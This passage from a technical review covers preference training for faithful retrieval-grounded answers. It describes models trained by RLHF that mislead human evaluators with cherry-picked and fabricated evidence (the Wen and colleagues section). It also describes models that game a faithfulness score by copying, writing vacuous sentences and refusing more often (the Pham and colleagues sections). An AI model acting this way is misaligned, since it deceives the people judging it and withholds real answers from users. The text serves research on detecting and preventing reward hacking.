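SSFO performs well for a method trained on so few pairs. Context-DPO used about 5,000 examples, and two other training methods, Trust-Align and ChatQA, used about 15,000 and 30,000. Trust-Align and ChatQA left Llama-3-8B below its untrained score on ordinary Natural Questions passages, while SSFO raised it from 80% to 84%. DECORE, which changes how the model picks words and needs no training, reached 82% on the same passages but requires extra computation for every answer. SSFO trained only on English, yet Llama-3-8B also improved by about 5 points on questions in Spanish and 6 in Chinese. Larger models gained less. On NQ-Swap,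 the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 14 points, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved by 3.

The effect of λ is less certain. It lowered Mistral's score on NQ-Swap, and several of the gains are only a point or two, measured on answers sampled with some randomness. The results also do not show that displacement itself helped. A higher λ also penalises remembered answers more strongly, which could improve faithfulness whatever happened to the preferred answer's probability. A cleaner test would use the same pairs, stop the preferred answer from losing probability, and check whether the gains disappeared.

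The scoring also accepts any response that contains the expected words. When asked what cultural imperialism is often called, the SSFO model repeated most of the passage's opening sentence, which doesn't contain the answer. Tang and colleagues correctly count this response as faithful, but it suggests that some of the probability moved to copying the passage.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

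The two papers don't conflict in theory. Razin and colleagues allow that displacement can be benign, and Tang and colleagues use Razin's formula to argue that this is the case in SSFO. But their practical advice differs, since Razin and colleagues discard pairs that cause displacement, while Tang and colleagues encourage it.

The difference probably comes from the preference pairs. Most pairs in the safety data compared two refusals, and the main alternative to refusing was to comply. In SSFO, the two answers come from different sources of knowledge. Because the passage is in the prompt, the likely alternatives when both answers lose probability include many based on the passage.

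Faithfulness data can easily contain these dangerous pairs. Suppose a judge compares two faithful bridge answers and picks the one that reads better. Training then lowers the probability of the other faithful answer, and if similar answers also become less likely, the answer with the strike may become more likely. Dropping pairs in which both answers are fully supported would avoid this, but would also remove the ties that can stop a model from learning to prefer length. SSFO's results provide little evidence about such pairs, and using λ above 1 on them looks risky. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which encouraging displacement made a model's text unreadable.

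### Pairs that differ in one name or date

Suppose the passage gives the year as 1932, the preferred answer is "The bridge opened in 1932", and the rejected answer is the same except that it ends in 1933. The shared words cancel, so the update depends only on the year. The probability of 1932 can fall only because training also changes the hidden embedding, which affects every token's score. If the model could adjust each year's score separately, that probability could only rise.

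The CHES score can't help here. It uses the hidden embeddings before each token, and these are identical for the two answers if the year is a single final token. The score is then exactly 0, whether the rejected answer ends in 1933 or in something absurd. What remains is the output vectors, about which the two accounts lead to different expectations:

- On Razin and colleagues' account, 1932 and 1933 are a little like "Sure" and "Yes". Their vectors are probably similar, most of what they share cancels, and a third year could gain at the expense of both.
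- On Tang and colleagues' account, 1932 gains because it is in the passage. This assumes that its vector is far from that of 1933, which is much less plausible for two years than for "right" and "yourself".

The nearest direct measurement supports the more optimistic view. Bi and colleagues trained models on Context-DPO pairs, whose answers differ almost only in swapped names. They then located the tokens that distinguish an answer based on the prompt from one based on memory, using 2,000 questions from another data set. The average score of the tokens that followed the prompt rose by 16.8 to 21.0 points across the models, on a scale that the paper gives in per cent. So the right name usually scored higher at the point where the two answers differ. They don't report the probability of whole preferred answers, which could still have fallen if the models moved away from the template's wording,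 but that kind of displacement would be harmless.

Evidence from outside question answering is less reassuring. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (*TAB-PO*, 2026) trained models to extract structured records from text, using pairs that often differ in a single label. They argue that DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers while correct but uncertain labels lose probability. On a set of clinical messages, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score for the main labels from 73.4 after SFT to 68.3. Training with their own loss, which adds an SFT penalty only for tokens of the preferred answer to which the model still assigns low probability, gave a score of 78.8. But DPO improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, and Fodeh and colleagues infer the loss of probability mostly from where the penalty was active.

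Pairs with small differences can still be useful. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that DPO works best when useful differences make up a large share of all the differences between two answers, which favours changing one fact and nothing else. Ignoring the shared words altogether seems unwise. When *TD-DPO* (2026) removed them from the loss in a clinical dialogue task, the score on a test of sycophancy fell from 92 to 88 and the responses became longer and more repetitive. A simpler precaution is to track the probability of the deciding word separately from that of the whole answer. If the probability of 1932 rises while that of the whole answer falls, the model has probably just changed its wording, but if the probability of another year rises, training is going wrong.

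### Keeping the preferred answer from falling

Most changes to the loss are meant to limit displacement. The simplest adds an SFT term, as Kebir and colleagues did for clarifying questions, so that the loss depends on the preferred answer's own probability as well as on the gap between the two answers. DPOP penalises the model whenever that probability drops. *MaPPO* reduces the push against the rejected answer, the reverse of raising λ. *ACPO* restrains the preferred answer's reward, so that most of the change occurs in the rejected answer's reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived.

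In Fodeh and colleagues' test on clinical messages, DPOP, which protects the probability of the preferred answer as a whole, scored 69.8 with the small Qwen model, barely better than DPO. This suggests that a few important words can lose probability even when the whole answer's probability doesn't fall.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that training with GRPO can fail to make correct answers more likely, or can make them less likely. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) then tracked this problem in models that run searches to answer questions and are rewarded for correct answers. Between about steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising while correct responses became less likely. After that, their probability dropped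 sharply and training collapsed.

One cause was that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalised good searches in responses that ended with wrong answers. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses started with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when a response loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible. With this penalty, average scores on seven sets of questions were 45% higher than with plain GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 37% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one, though much of that gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse.

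## What human and model judges prefer

Protecting the preferred answer's probability only helps if that answer is the more faithful one. The people and models who choose between answers don't always check the passages, so they may be rewarding something other than faithfulness. Some of the best evidence on this comes from websites where people read two answers with citations and vote for one. Researchers can then check whether answers supported by their citations won more votes.

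### Votes from the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected users' votes on answers from models that search the web, over seven weeks in the spring of 2025. A user wrote a request on the site, and two anonymous models each searched the web and answered it, with clickable citations in the text. The user could then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both. The site drew 11,650 users from 136 countries, who cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only a fifth of the requests were simple factual questions, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

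To see what wins votes, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ · (A's lead on the feature)

The feature could be length or the number of citations, measured on a normalised scale. If γ is 0, the feature doesn't help predict votes. If γ is 0.29, an answer one unit higher on the feature beats an otherwise equal answer 57% of the time. The estimates of γ were 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations, so voters tended to choose longer answers and answers with more citations.

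For about 800 conversations, the researchers also downloaded the cited web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and classified the cited page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The researchers found that the citations labelled irrelevant included tangential sources and invented connections, but also inferences that went slightly beyond what the source said. The labels had no category for partial support, so voters may have found some of these citations useful. Longer answers also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for length. Contradicting citations may have been too rare to measure well, so the result for them doesn't show that voters tolerate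 them. Still, if voters had checked many of the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones, so most voters probably noticed the citations without opening them.

Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to favour answers less when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or too static for the question. This preference may be sensible, but it doesn't depend on whether the source supports the claim.

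### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site collected 20,832 votes in all.

The two answers on this site are easier to compare. A search system retrieves up to 30 passages from scientific papers and gives the same passages to both models. Another model then removes formatting such as bold text and puts the citations in a standard style. This makes appearance less likely to decide which answer wins, although the answers can still differ in length.

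Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to check, for 3,000 votes, whether each citation supported the claim the answer attributed to it. They grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones.

| Feature of the answer | Public voters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
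| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

Here citations helped when they supported the text and hurt about as much when they didn't, which may be why the number of citations alone made so little difference.

The votes were also fairly consistent. When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged a pair again after at least two weeks repeated their earlier choice 94% of the time. In a check of 100 pairs from the public site, experts agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean users voted carelessly, because only the user knew what they wanted from the request.

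### Why the two sites disagree

The obvious explanation is that researchers know the literature and care about citations. A biologist may notice without opening a cited paper that it doesn't say what the answer claims. Most people who ask for a laptop recommendation don't know the cited pages that well.

But the sites also differ in how the models got their sources. On the public site, each model did its own searching, so an answer with many loosely related citations may also have come from a more thorough search. Voters may have liked what the search found rather than the citations. On the research site, both models had the same passages, so a poor citation couldn't be a side effect of better retrieval.

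The grouping of citations probably matters less. Contradictions could have lowered the combined coefficient on the research site, but only if they were common or voters disliked them strongly. The checking also differed, since one model compared single claims with whole web pages and the other compared a full answer with an extract from a paper.

The existing votes can't separate the effects of these differences. A useful experiment would show both groups the same pairs, with the same passages and citation labels. The results so far suggest that some voters reward answers that the sources support, at least when they know the subject and the answers are otherwise comparable, but not that people do so by default.

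### Fewer citations, but more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the research site's votes, leaving out ties, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026). They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. Thirty-one annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them had judged these comparisons.

They separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources. Diversity is the entropy of the citations:

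diversity = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of those four papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the diversity at 2.

In the research site's votes, a lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA the effects were +11.7 and −6.5 points, but these estimates are much less precise because they come from only 169 comparisons.

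Zhao and colleagues instead found a small positive effect of citation count in much the same votes, probably because their analysis held different things constant. When two answers cite equally diverse sources, the one with more citations mostly repeats the same sources, so voters may have disliked repetition rather than citations in general. When Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much content one answer had that the other lacked, length had no significant effect on these votes, so longer answers may have won mainly because they contained more information.

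The numbered citations in ResearchQA answers sometimes don't match the reference list at the end. A number in the text may have no entry in the list, or an entry may never be cited. Annotators penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The penalty is reasonable, since a reader can't check a missing reference, but anyone can spot a mismatch without reading the sources, and a correctly listed reference can still fail to support the claim. Of the findings from these two sets of votes, only the coefficients for supporting and unsupporting citations directly concern faithfulness.

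### Training a model to convince people

Votes show what people like, but not what a model learns from being rewarded for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using Llama-2-7B, a small and now very old model. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and kept only two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it using the passage.

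This setup is close to retrieval-grounded answering but has no search step. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate people's answers and arguments, then trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on judgments of such arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, the site on which the public search site was built.

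Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering judged answers to 250 questions. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Neither form of training made the model much more accurate, but both changed how people judged its answers.

| | Reward from judged arguments | Reward from general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
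| Judgements that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Judgements that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% |

With the first reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. If accuracy stayed the same, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 percentage points, while the share that were right and approved fell by about 5. This implies that the model became more convincing, but also that its right answers became harder to recognise. The paper's title leaves out this second effect. With general votes, the share of answers that were right and approved rose by about 1 percentage point, so nearly all the change was in the wrong answers.

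Before training, the model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one option at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and used evidence that people found more persuasive, some of it cherry-picked from the passage and some made up. In one case, an evaluator approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.

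The researchers checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators under the first reward model and 76% under the second, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes before and after training. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

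The time limit is the main reason for caution. Getting through 5,000 tokens in three minutes requires reading well over 1,000 words a minute, several times the normal speed. People were therefore mostly judging the argument, and they were wrong over 40% of the time even before training. They would surely do better with two short passages like those about the Ostrey Bridge. But people who vote on chatbot answers often spend only a minute or so, and real retrieved passages can be long, so the conditions aren't that artificial. The experiment also tested only one small model, and a stronger one might have earned reward more easily by answering correctly.

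### Model judges without the sources

Careful human labels are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. Hou and colleagues gave the research site's pairs to four open models. Three were general models (Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, was trained to judge. Each model received the question and both answers, including citations, but not the cited papers.

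The table shows how a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. Values in brackets aren't statistically significant.

| The answer has | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| More text | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
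| More content that the other lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

The three general models favoured longer answers, even though the researchers showed no clear preference on these pairs. Telling the judges to ignore length hardly changed their decisions. Skywork had no length bias here, probably because of its training, but it penalised extra citations far more than the researchers did. On ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalised a mismatch between the citations and the reference list.

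People can be more biased towards length than models. On ResearchQA, longer answers gained 21.4 points with the human annotators, but at most 11.2 with the model judges.

In another test, Hou and colleagues corrupted one answer's reference list without changing its text. Shuffling the words in each title or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Incorrect past years did more harm than future years, although a judge checking whether references were valid should have penalised future years more, since they are impossible. The judges may simply have liked references that looked recent, though none of them showed a significant preference for newer citations in the research site's pairs.

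Model judges also often disagree with researchers about which answer is better overall. Zhao and colleagues tested model judges on 2,000 pairs of answers that researchers had voted on, again without showing the judges the papers. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the researchers' vote 65.1% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst at 57.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025, but any judge that can't see the sources has to guess whether an unfamiliar claim is supported.

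### Reward models with the passages

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges and reward models that had the retrieved passages in their prompt. The benchmark contains 1,485 pairs of answers written by 24 models. Besides general helpfulness and safety, it covers reasoning across several passages, precise citation, refusal when the passages lack the answer, and conflicts between passages.

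Four commercial language models graded the answers, and the researchers dropped those with conflicting grades. The resulting preferences correlated with human ones at 0.84 on average, though at only 0.74 for reasoning and 0.78 for citation. The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many difficult cases, and it can't remove a mistake that all four models make.

The table gives the percentage of pairs for which some of the 45 tested models picked the same answer as the label.

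| Judge or reward model | General helpfulness | Citation | Refusal | Conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 85.9 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 80.5 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 69.8 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Command R+ | 67.5 | 63.4 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

Skywork-Critic had the best overall score, but it got almost a third of the citation pairs wrong. Command R+ scored close to chance on refusals and conflicts, so a model built to answer from documents isn't necessarily good at judging such answers. Models trained with DPO also tended to do poorly when their implicit reward was used to judge answers.

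A high score doesn't necessarily show that a judge rewards faithfulness. In the conflict pairs, some passages contain false information and the preferred answer is the true one, so a judge could choose correctly by relying on its own knowledge. But the scores do seem useful in practice, since Jin and colleagues found that reward models with higher scores also picked better answers from several written by a generator.

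One way to improve these judges is to train them on pairs in which the preferred answer is the one better supported by the sources. *RAGferee* (2025) converts question-answering data sets into such pairs, prioritising grounding in the passages over style. Reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters trained on only about 4,000 of these pairs beat general reward models of over 70 billion on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests how well models judge answers against supplied text. The improvement was 15.5 points, although some of the larger models had been trained on up to 2.4 million general pairs. This suggests that general preference data contains little about faithfulness, and that a small amount of data that targets it can make up for the gap.

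*RAG-Reward* (2025) uses automatic grading instead. It scores answers from several models on four measures, including hallucination and completeness, and trains a reward model on the results. Because the scores must be combined into a single preference, a much more complete answer may beat a slightly more faithful one.

### What a generator would learn from these labels

Wen and colleagues trained a generator on their labels and measured the result. For the other sources, the effect of training a generator is inferred from the judges' preferences.

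A generator trained on the public votes would probably learn to add citations whether or not they support the claim. Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and irrelevant ones are easier to produce because the model doesn't need to find a supporting passage. In the bridge example, these voters would prefer an answer that cites both passages after every sentence to one that cites only the passage giving the date.

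The researchers' votes would discourage this, but only up to a point. Suppose a citation has a probability p of supporting its claim, and one extra citation of either kind counts equally. Its expected effect on the reward is then

0.155p − 0.154(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about one half, so the generator would gain by adding any citation that was more likely right than wrong. The true threshold may well be higher, because the coefficients are for normalised counts. If unsupporting citations vary less from answer to answer than supporting ones, each one counts against the answer more than this calculation assumes. These votes might also teach a generator to avoid citing the same source repeatedly, which is awkward when one passage supports most of the answer, as Passage 1 does for the bridge.

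Labels from model judges that can't see the sources seem to pose the greatest risk to faithfulness. All four judges favoured answers with content that the other answer lacked, and an invented claim adds such content. The steelworks strike is plausible enough that a judge without the passages has no reason to reject it. A generator trained on these labels would probably write more and invent more, and present it all with a tidy and diverse list of references.

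Giving the judge the passages should help a great deal, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a judge labels 68% of citation pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, its labels still favour the better citation on average, but the training signal is weaker. The difference in reward that fits these labels is log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, compared with 2.9 for labels that are right 95% of the time. Systematic mistakes are worse because the generator can learn them. If a judge regularly accepts a passage as support because it is on the right topic, the generator would learn to cite passages on that topic whether or not they support the claim.

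## How a generator raises its faithfulness score without grounding more

Even with an accurate judge, a model can raise its faithfulness score without getting better at grounding its own writing in the sources. This is reward hacking, which *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal until the goal itself suffers. If the score is the share of sentences that the passages support, a model can raise it by copying more, writing less, or writing sentences that say too little for any checker to reject.

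### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of five words that also appears in the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words are copied, and as authored otherwise. By this rule, "The bridge opened to road traffic on 14 May 1932, eight months behind schedule" is copied, while "Drivers could use the Ostrey Bridge from May 1932, when it replaced a ferry" is authored.

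Copied sentences rarely fail a support check, because they repeat the text that the checker compares them with. Before any training, the checker rejected 15% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA and 4% of those it copied. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, it rejected 24% of the written sentences and 3% of the copied ones. Human annotators found a similar gap in RAGTruth, another collection of answers, with errors in 12.2% of written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap doesn't come only from the checker.

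The effect on the score takes one line of algebra. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for authored sentences. The score R is the average of the two support rates, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is:

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker marks as supported 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 95% of those it copies from the sources. If the model copies a fifth of its sentences, the score is 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. If it copies four fifths, the score rises to 0.92, even though the rate for sentences it writes itself is still 80%.

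Near-copies have the same advantage. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences into thirds by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 75% of the least similar third, 86% of the middle third and 91% of the closest. It is probably right to accept more of the closer copies, because the error rate in the RAGTruth labels also fell steadily as sentences copied more. But this means a model can raise its score by copying instead of learning to write faithful sentences of its own, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

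### Five ways of training on the score

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this score and tested it on ASQA. The table shows the results, as percentages except for the word counts. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the question alone already supports.

| Training | Score | Short answers included | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous |
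|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

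Every method raised the score, and every method lowered the share of ASQA's short answers that the model's responses contained.

Plain GRPO did the most damage. By the end of training, 81% of the model's answers contained no authored sentences. Copying can't account for the whole rise in the score, because an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 96% at the untrained model's support rates. The model must also have learned to choose the safest sentences, or to stop before it reached a riskier one.

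After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B instead copied almost nothing and mostly wrote sentences like "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its responses had a faithfulness score of 99.8% but contained only 0.5% of the short answers.

### Why each penalty moves the problem

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the score. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a on the training questions, which was 0.071 for this model, so that copying a sentence no longer scored higher than writing one. The model then copied less. But the checker rejects sentences that share few words with the passages more often than other sentences, unless they say very little or decline to answer. The model began to say less and to decline more often. It scored 92% while refusing 64.5% of questions, which is possible only if the checker accepts most refusals as supported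 statements.

A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to any departure from the reference model, whatever its direction. The penalty is small when the generator does more of what the reference model already does. Raising refusals from 6.1% to 14.7% can add as little as 0.05 to the KL divergence. With the coefficient of 0.04 used here, that subtracts about 0.002 from the objective, so even a small gain in score outweighs it.

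The models also drifted in different ways. The KL-penalised version of Qwen3.5-4B refused 44% of the time, averaged over five sets of questions, up from 5%. The two Llama models refused about as often as before but copied more. Across the four models and five sets, training with either penalty led to more copying, shorter answers, more vacuous sentences or more refusals in about nine cases out of ten.

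DPO moved less far towards short, copied answers than plain GRPO did, probably for two reasons. DPO's loss includes a pull towards the reference model, which plain GRPO lacked. DPO's pairs also came from the untrained model, whose answers averaged about 74 words, so few pairs can have favoured a 14-word quotation. GRPO kept sampling from the model as it changed, and each round of shorter, more heavily copied answers became the starting point for the next. But DPO copied more than GRPO with a KL penalty.

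The model copied because of how its preference pairs were chosen. For each question, the preferred answer was the one with the higher score, and higher-scoring answers tend to copy more. To remove this difference, Pham and colleagues built pairs whose two answers had nearly the same share of copied words and about the same number of sentences. DPO still raised copying from 38.8% to 44.9%. Matching on five-word runs doesn't remove other kinds of similarity to the source, and since the checker gives near-copies higher scores, the preferred answers probably still stayed closer to the source's wording. A model that learns to stay close to that wording can end up copying runs of five words or more.

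DPO also improved some results. According to a checker not used in training, the share of authored sentences with support rose from 82.5% to 91.0%, and the model wrote fewer vacuous sentences and refused less often. However, it wrote fewer sentences of its own and included slightly fewer of the right answers. These results come from one model and one set of questions, so they show that the problem can occur with DPO but are weak evidence of its usual size.

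### Over-optimisation and the limits of a KL penalty

Over-optimisation occurs when the training score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. Researchers first studied it with separate reward models, but DPO's implicit reward can cause the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. As the models moved away from their reference models, their summaries first improved and then got worse, often before one full pass through the data. Those models are old and small, but the more recent DPO run on Qwen3.5-9B fits the pattern, since its answers lost content after a single pass through the pairs.

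A KL penalty is the standard protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it fails depends on how often the reference model would write an answer with an extremely high score.

Suppose the reference model writes answers scoring at least t with a tiny probability δ. The trained model copies the reference most of the time, but with probability ε it writes one of these high-scoring answers. Its average score rises by about ε · t, while the KL divergence is at most ε · log(1/δ). Now compare two cases with t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.0001, so that the average score rises by about 100:

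- if the scores have a heavy tail, with δ = 1/t², then log(1/δ) is only 28 and the KL divergence is at most 0.003
- if they have a light tail, with δ = e^(−t), then log(1/δ) is 1,000,000 and the KL divergence is about 100

When a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, training can raise the score enormously with almost no penalty for diverging from the original model. If those extreme scores are errors, the answers are no better than before. When the scores are light-tailed, the penalty outweighs the gain. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with the light-tailed case.

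The faithfulness score never exceeds 1, so a heavy tail can't explain why the KL penalty failed on Qwen3.5-9B. The theory's prediction that the penalty works without a heavy tail assumes that a score's errors are independent of real quality. This score errs systematically, by giving full marks to copied and vacuous sentences.

The best model under a KL penalty, given by the formula from which DPO is derived, multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(R/β). With β = 0.04, an answer that scores 0.95 gains a factor of 12 over one that scores 0.85. With β = 0.4, the factor is 1.3. Neither factor depends on whether the extra 0.1 comes from better writing or from copying. Pham and colleagues conclude that a larger β would shrink the gain and the shortcut together, and that no value would reduce only the shortcut. This is convincing as theory, but they tested only 0.04 and zero.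 GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the exact factors in a real run would differ.

### Giving credit only for what the model writes

Since penalties leave the score itself unchanged, Pham and colleagues replace it. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. It must not be copied, the question alone must not support it, and the passages must. The credit for a sentence that passes the first two tests is

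φ(p) = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. A sentence at 0.6 earns 0.26, one at 0.9 earns 0.85 and one at 0.99 earns almost 1, so there is a reason to write sentences that the checker accepts with confidence.

ASC also replaces GRPO's comparison of whole answers with a comparison of sentences. It subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the group from each sentence's credit, then divides by the standard deviation of those credits. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO's whole-answer advantages would affect the sentences in untrained models' answers. They found that, among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise the probability of 76% of the supported, informative authored ones, 72% of the copied ones and 59% of the vacuous ones.

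The five bridge answers contain six sentences. The table compares the advantages from ASC with those from GRPO, which were worked out earlier with a score of 0 for the refusal. It assumes that the checker is certain about the two sentences that earn credit.

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use the Ostrey Bridge from May 1932, when it replaced a ferry. | +0.75 | +1.41 |
| The bridge opened to road traffic on 14 May 1932, eight months behind schedule. | +0.75 | −0.71 |
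| The Ostrey Bridge opened in May 1932. | −0.50 | +1.41 |
| A strike at the steelworks had delayed it. | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| The Ostrey Bridge opened at some point. | +0.75 | −0.71 |
| The passages do not contain enough information to answer this question. | −1.75 | −0.71 |

The third and fourth sentences come from the same answer. GRPO penalises the correct date along with the invented strike, while ASC treats them differently. But ASC penalises the copied sentence as heavily as the invented strike, although most readers would much prefer an accurate quotation to an invention.

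Pham and colleagues compared ASC with a simpler reward that also compares sentences but credits any sentence the checker marks as supported. Their averages cover five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. A language model from a different family judged the errors, and a separate checker counted the supported sentences.

| Model | Unsupported authored sentences (%): untrained | Sentence reward | ASC | Supported authored sentences per answer: untrained | Sentence reward | ASC |
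|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 | 14.7 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

ASC cut the error rate by 38% at the median and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. It also copied less and refused less often than the untrained model on every set. When human annotators checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ELI5 questions, the share of authored sentences they found unsupported also fell, from 33% to 25%.

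However, the simpler reward had the lower average error rate on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues still rank ASC first because they disqualify any result in which copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 percentage points, or in which answers become much shorter. The sentence reward raised copying by a median of 3.8 points, just over the limit. ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set under the 3-point limit, but in only 8 under a 10-point limit. ASC's clearest advantage is therefore that the model writes more supported material of its own. It is less clear that its sentences are more reliable than those from every other method.

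Whole-answer comparisons were close too. Counting ties as half, two model judges chose ASC's answers over the untrained model's 51% and 49% of the time. They chose ASC's answers over those from the sentence reward about 51% of the time. When people compared 75 pairs of answers from ASC and the untrained model, they preferred ASC's in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and the rest were ties. So ASC seems to reduce errors without making answers worse, and perhaps makes them a little better.

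### What each part of ASC contributes

Pham and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the results averaged over the five question sets.

| Version | Unsupported authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
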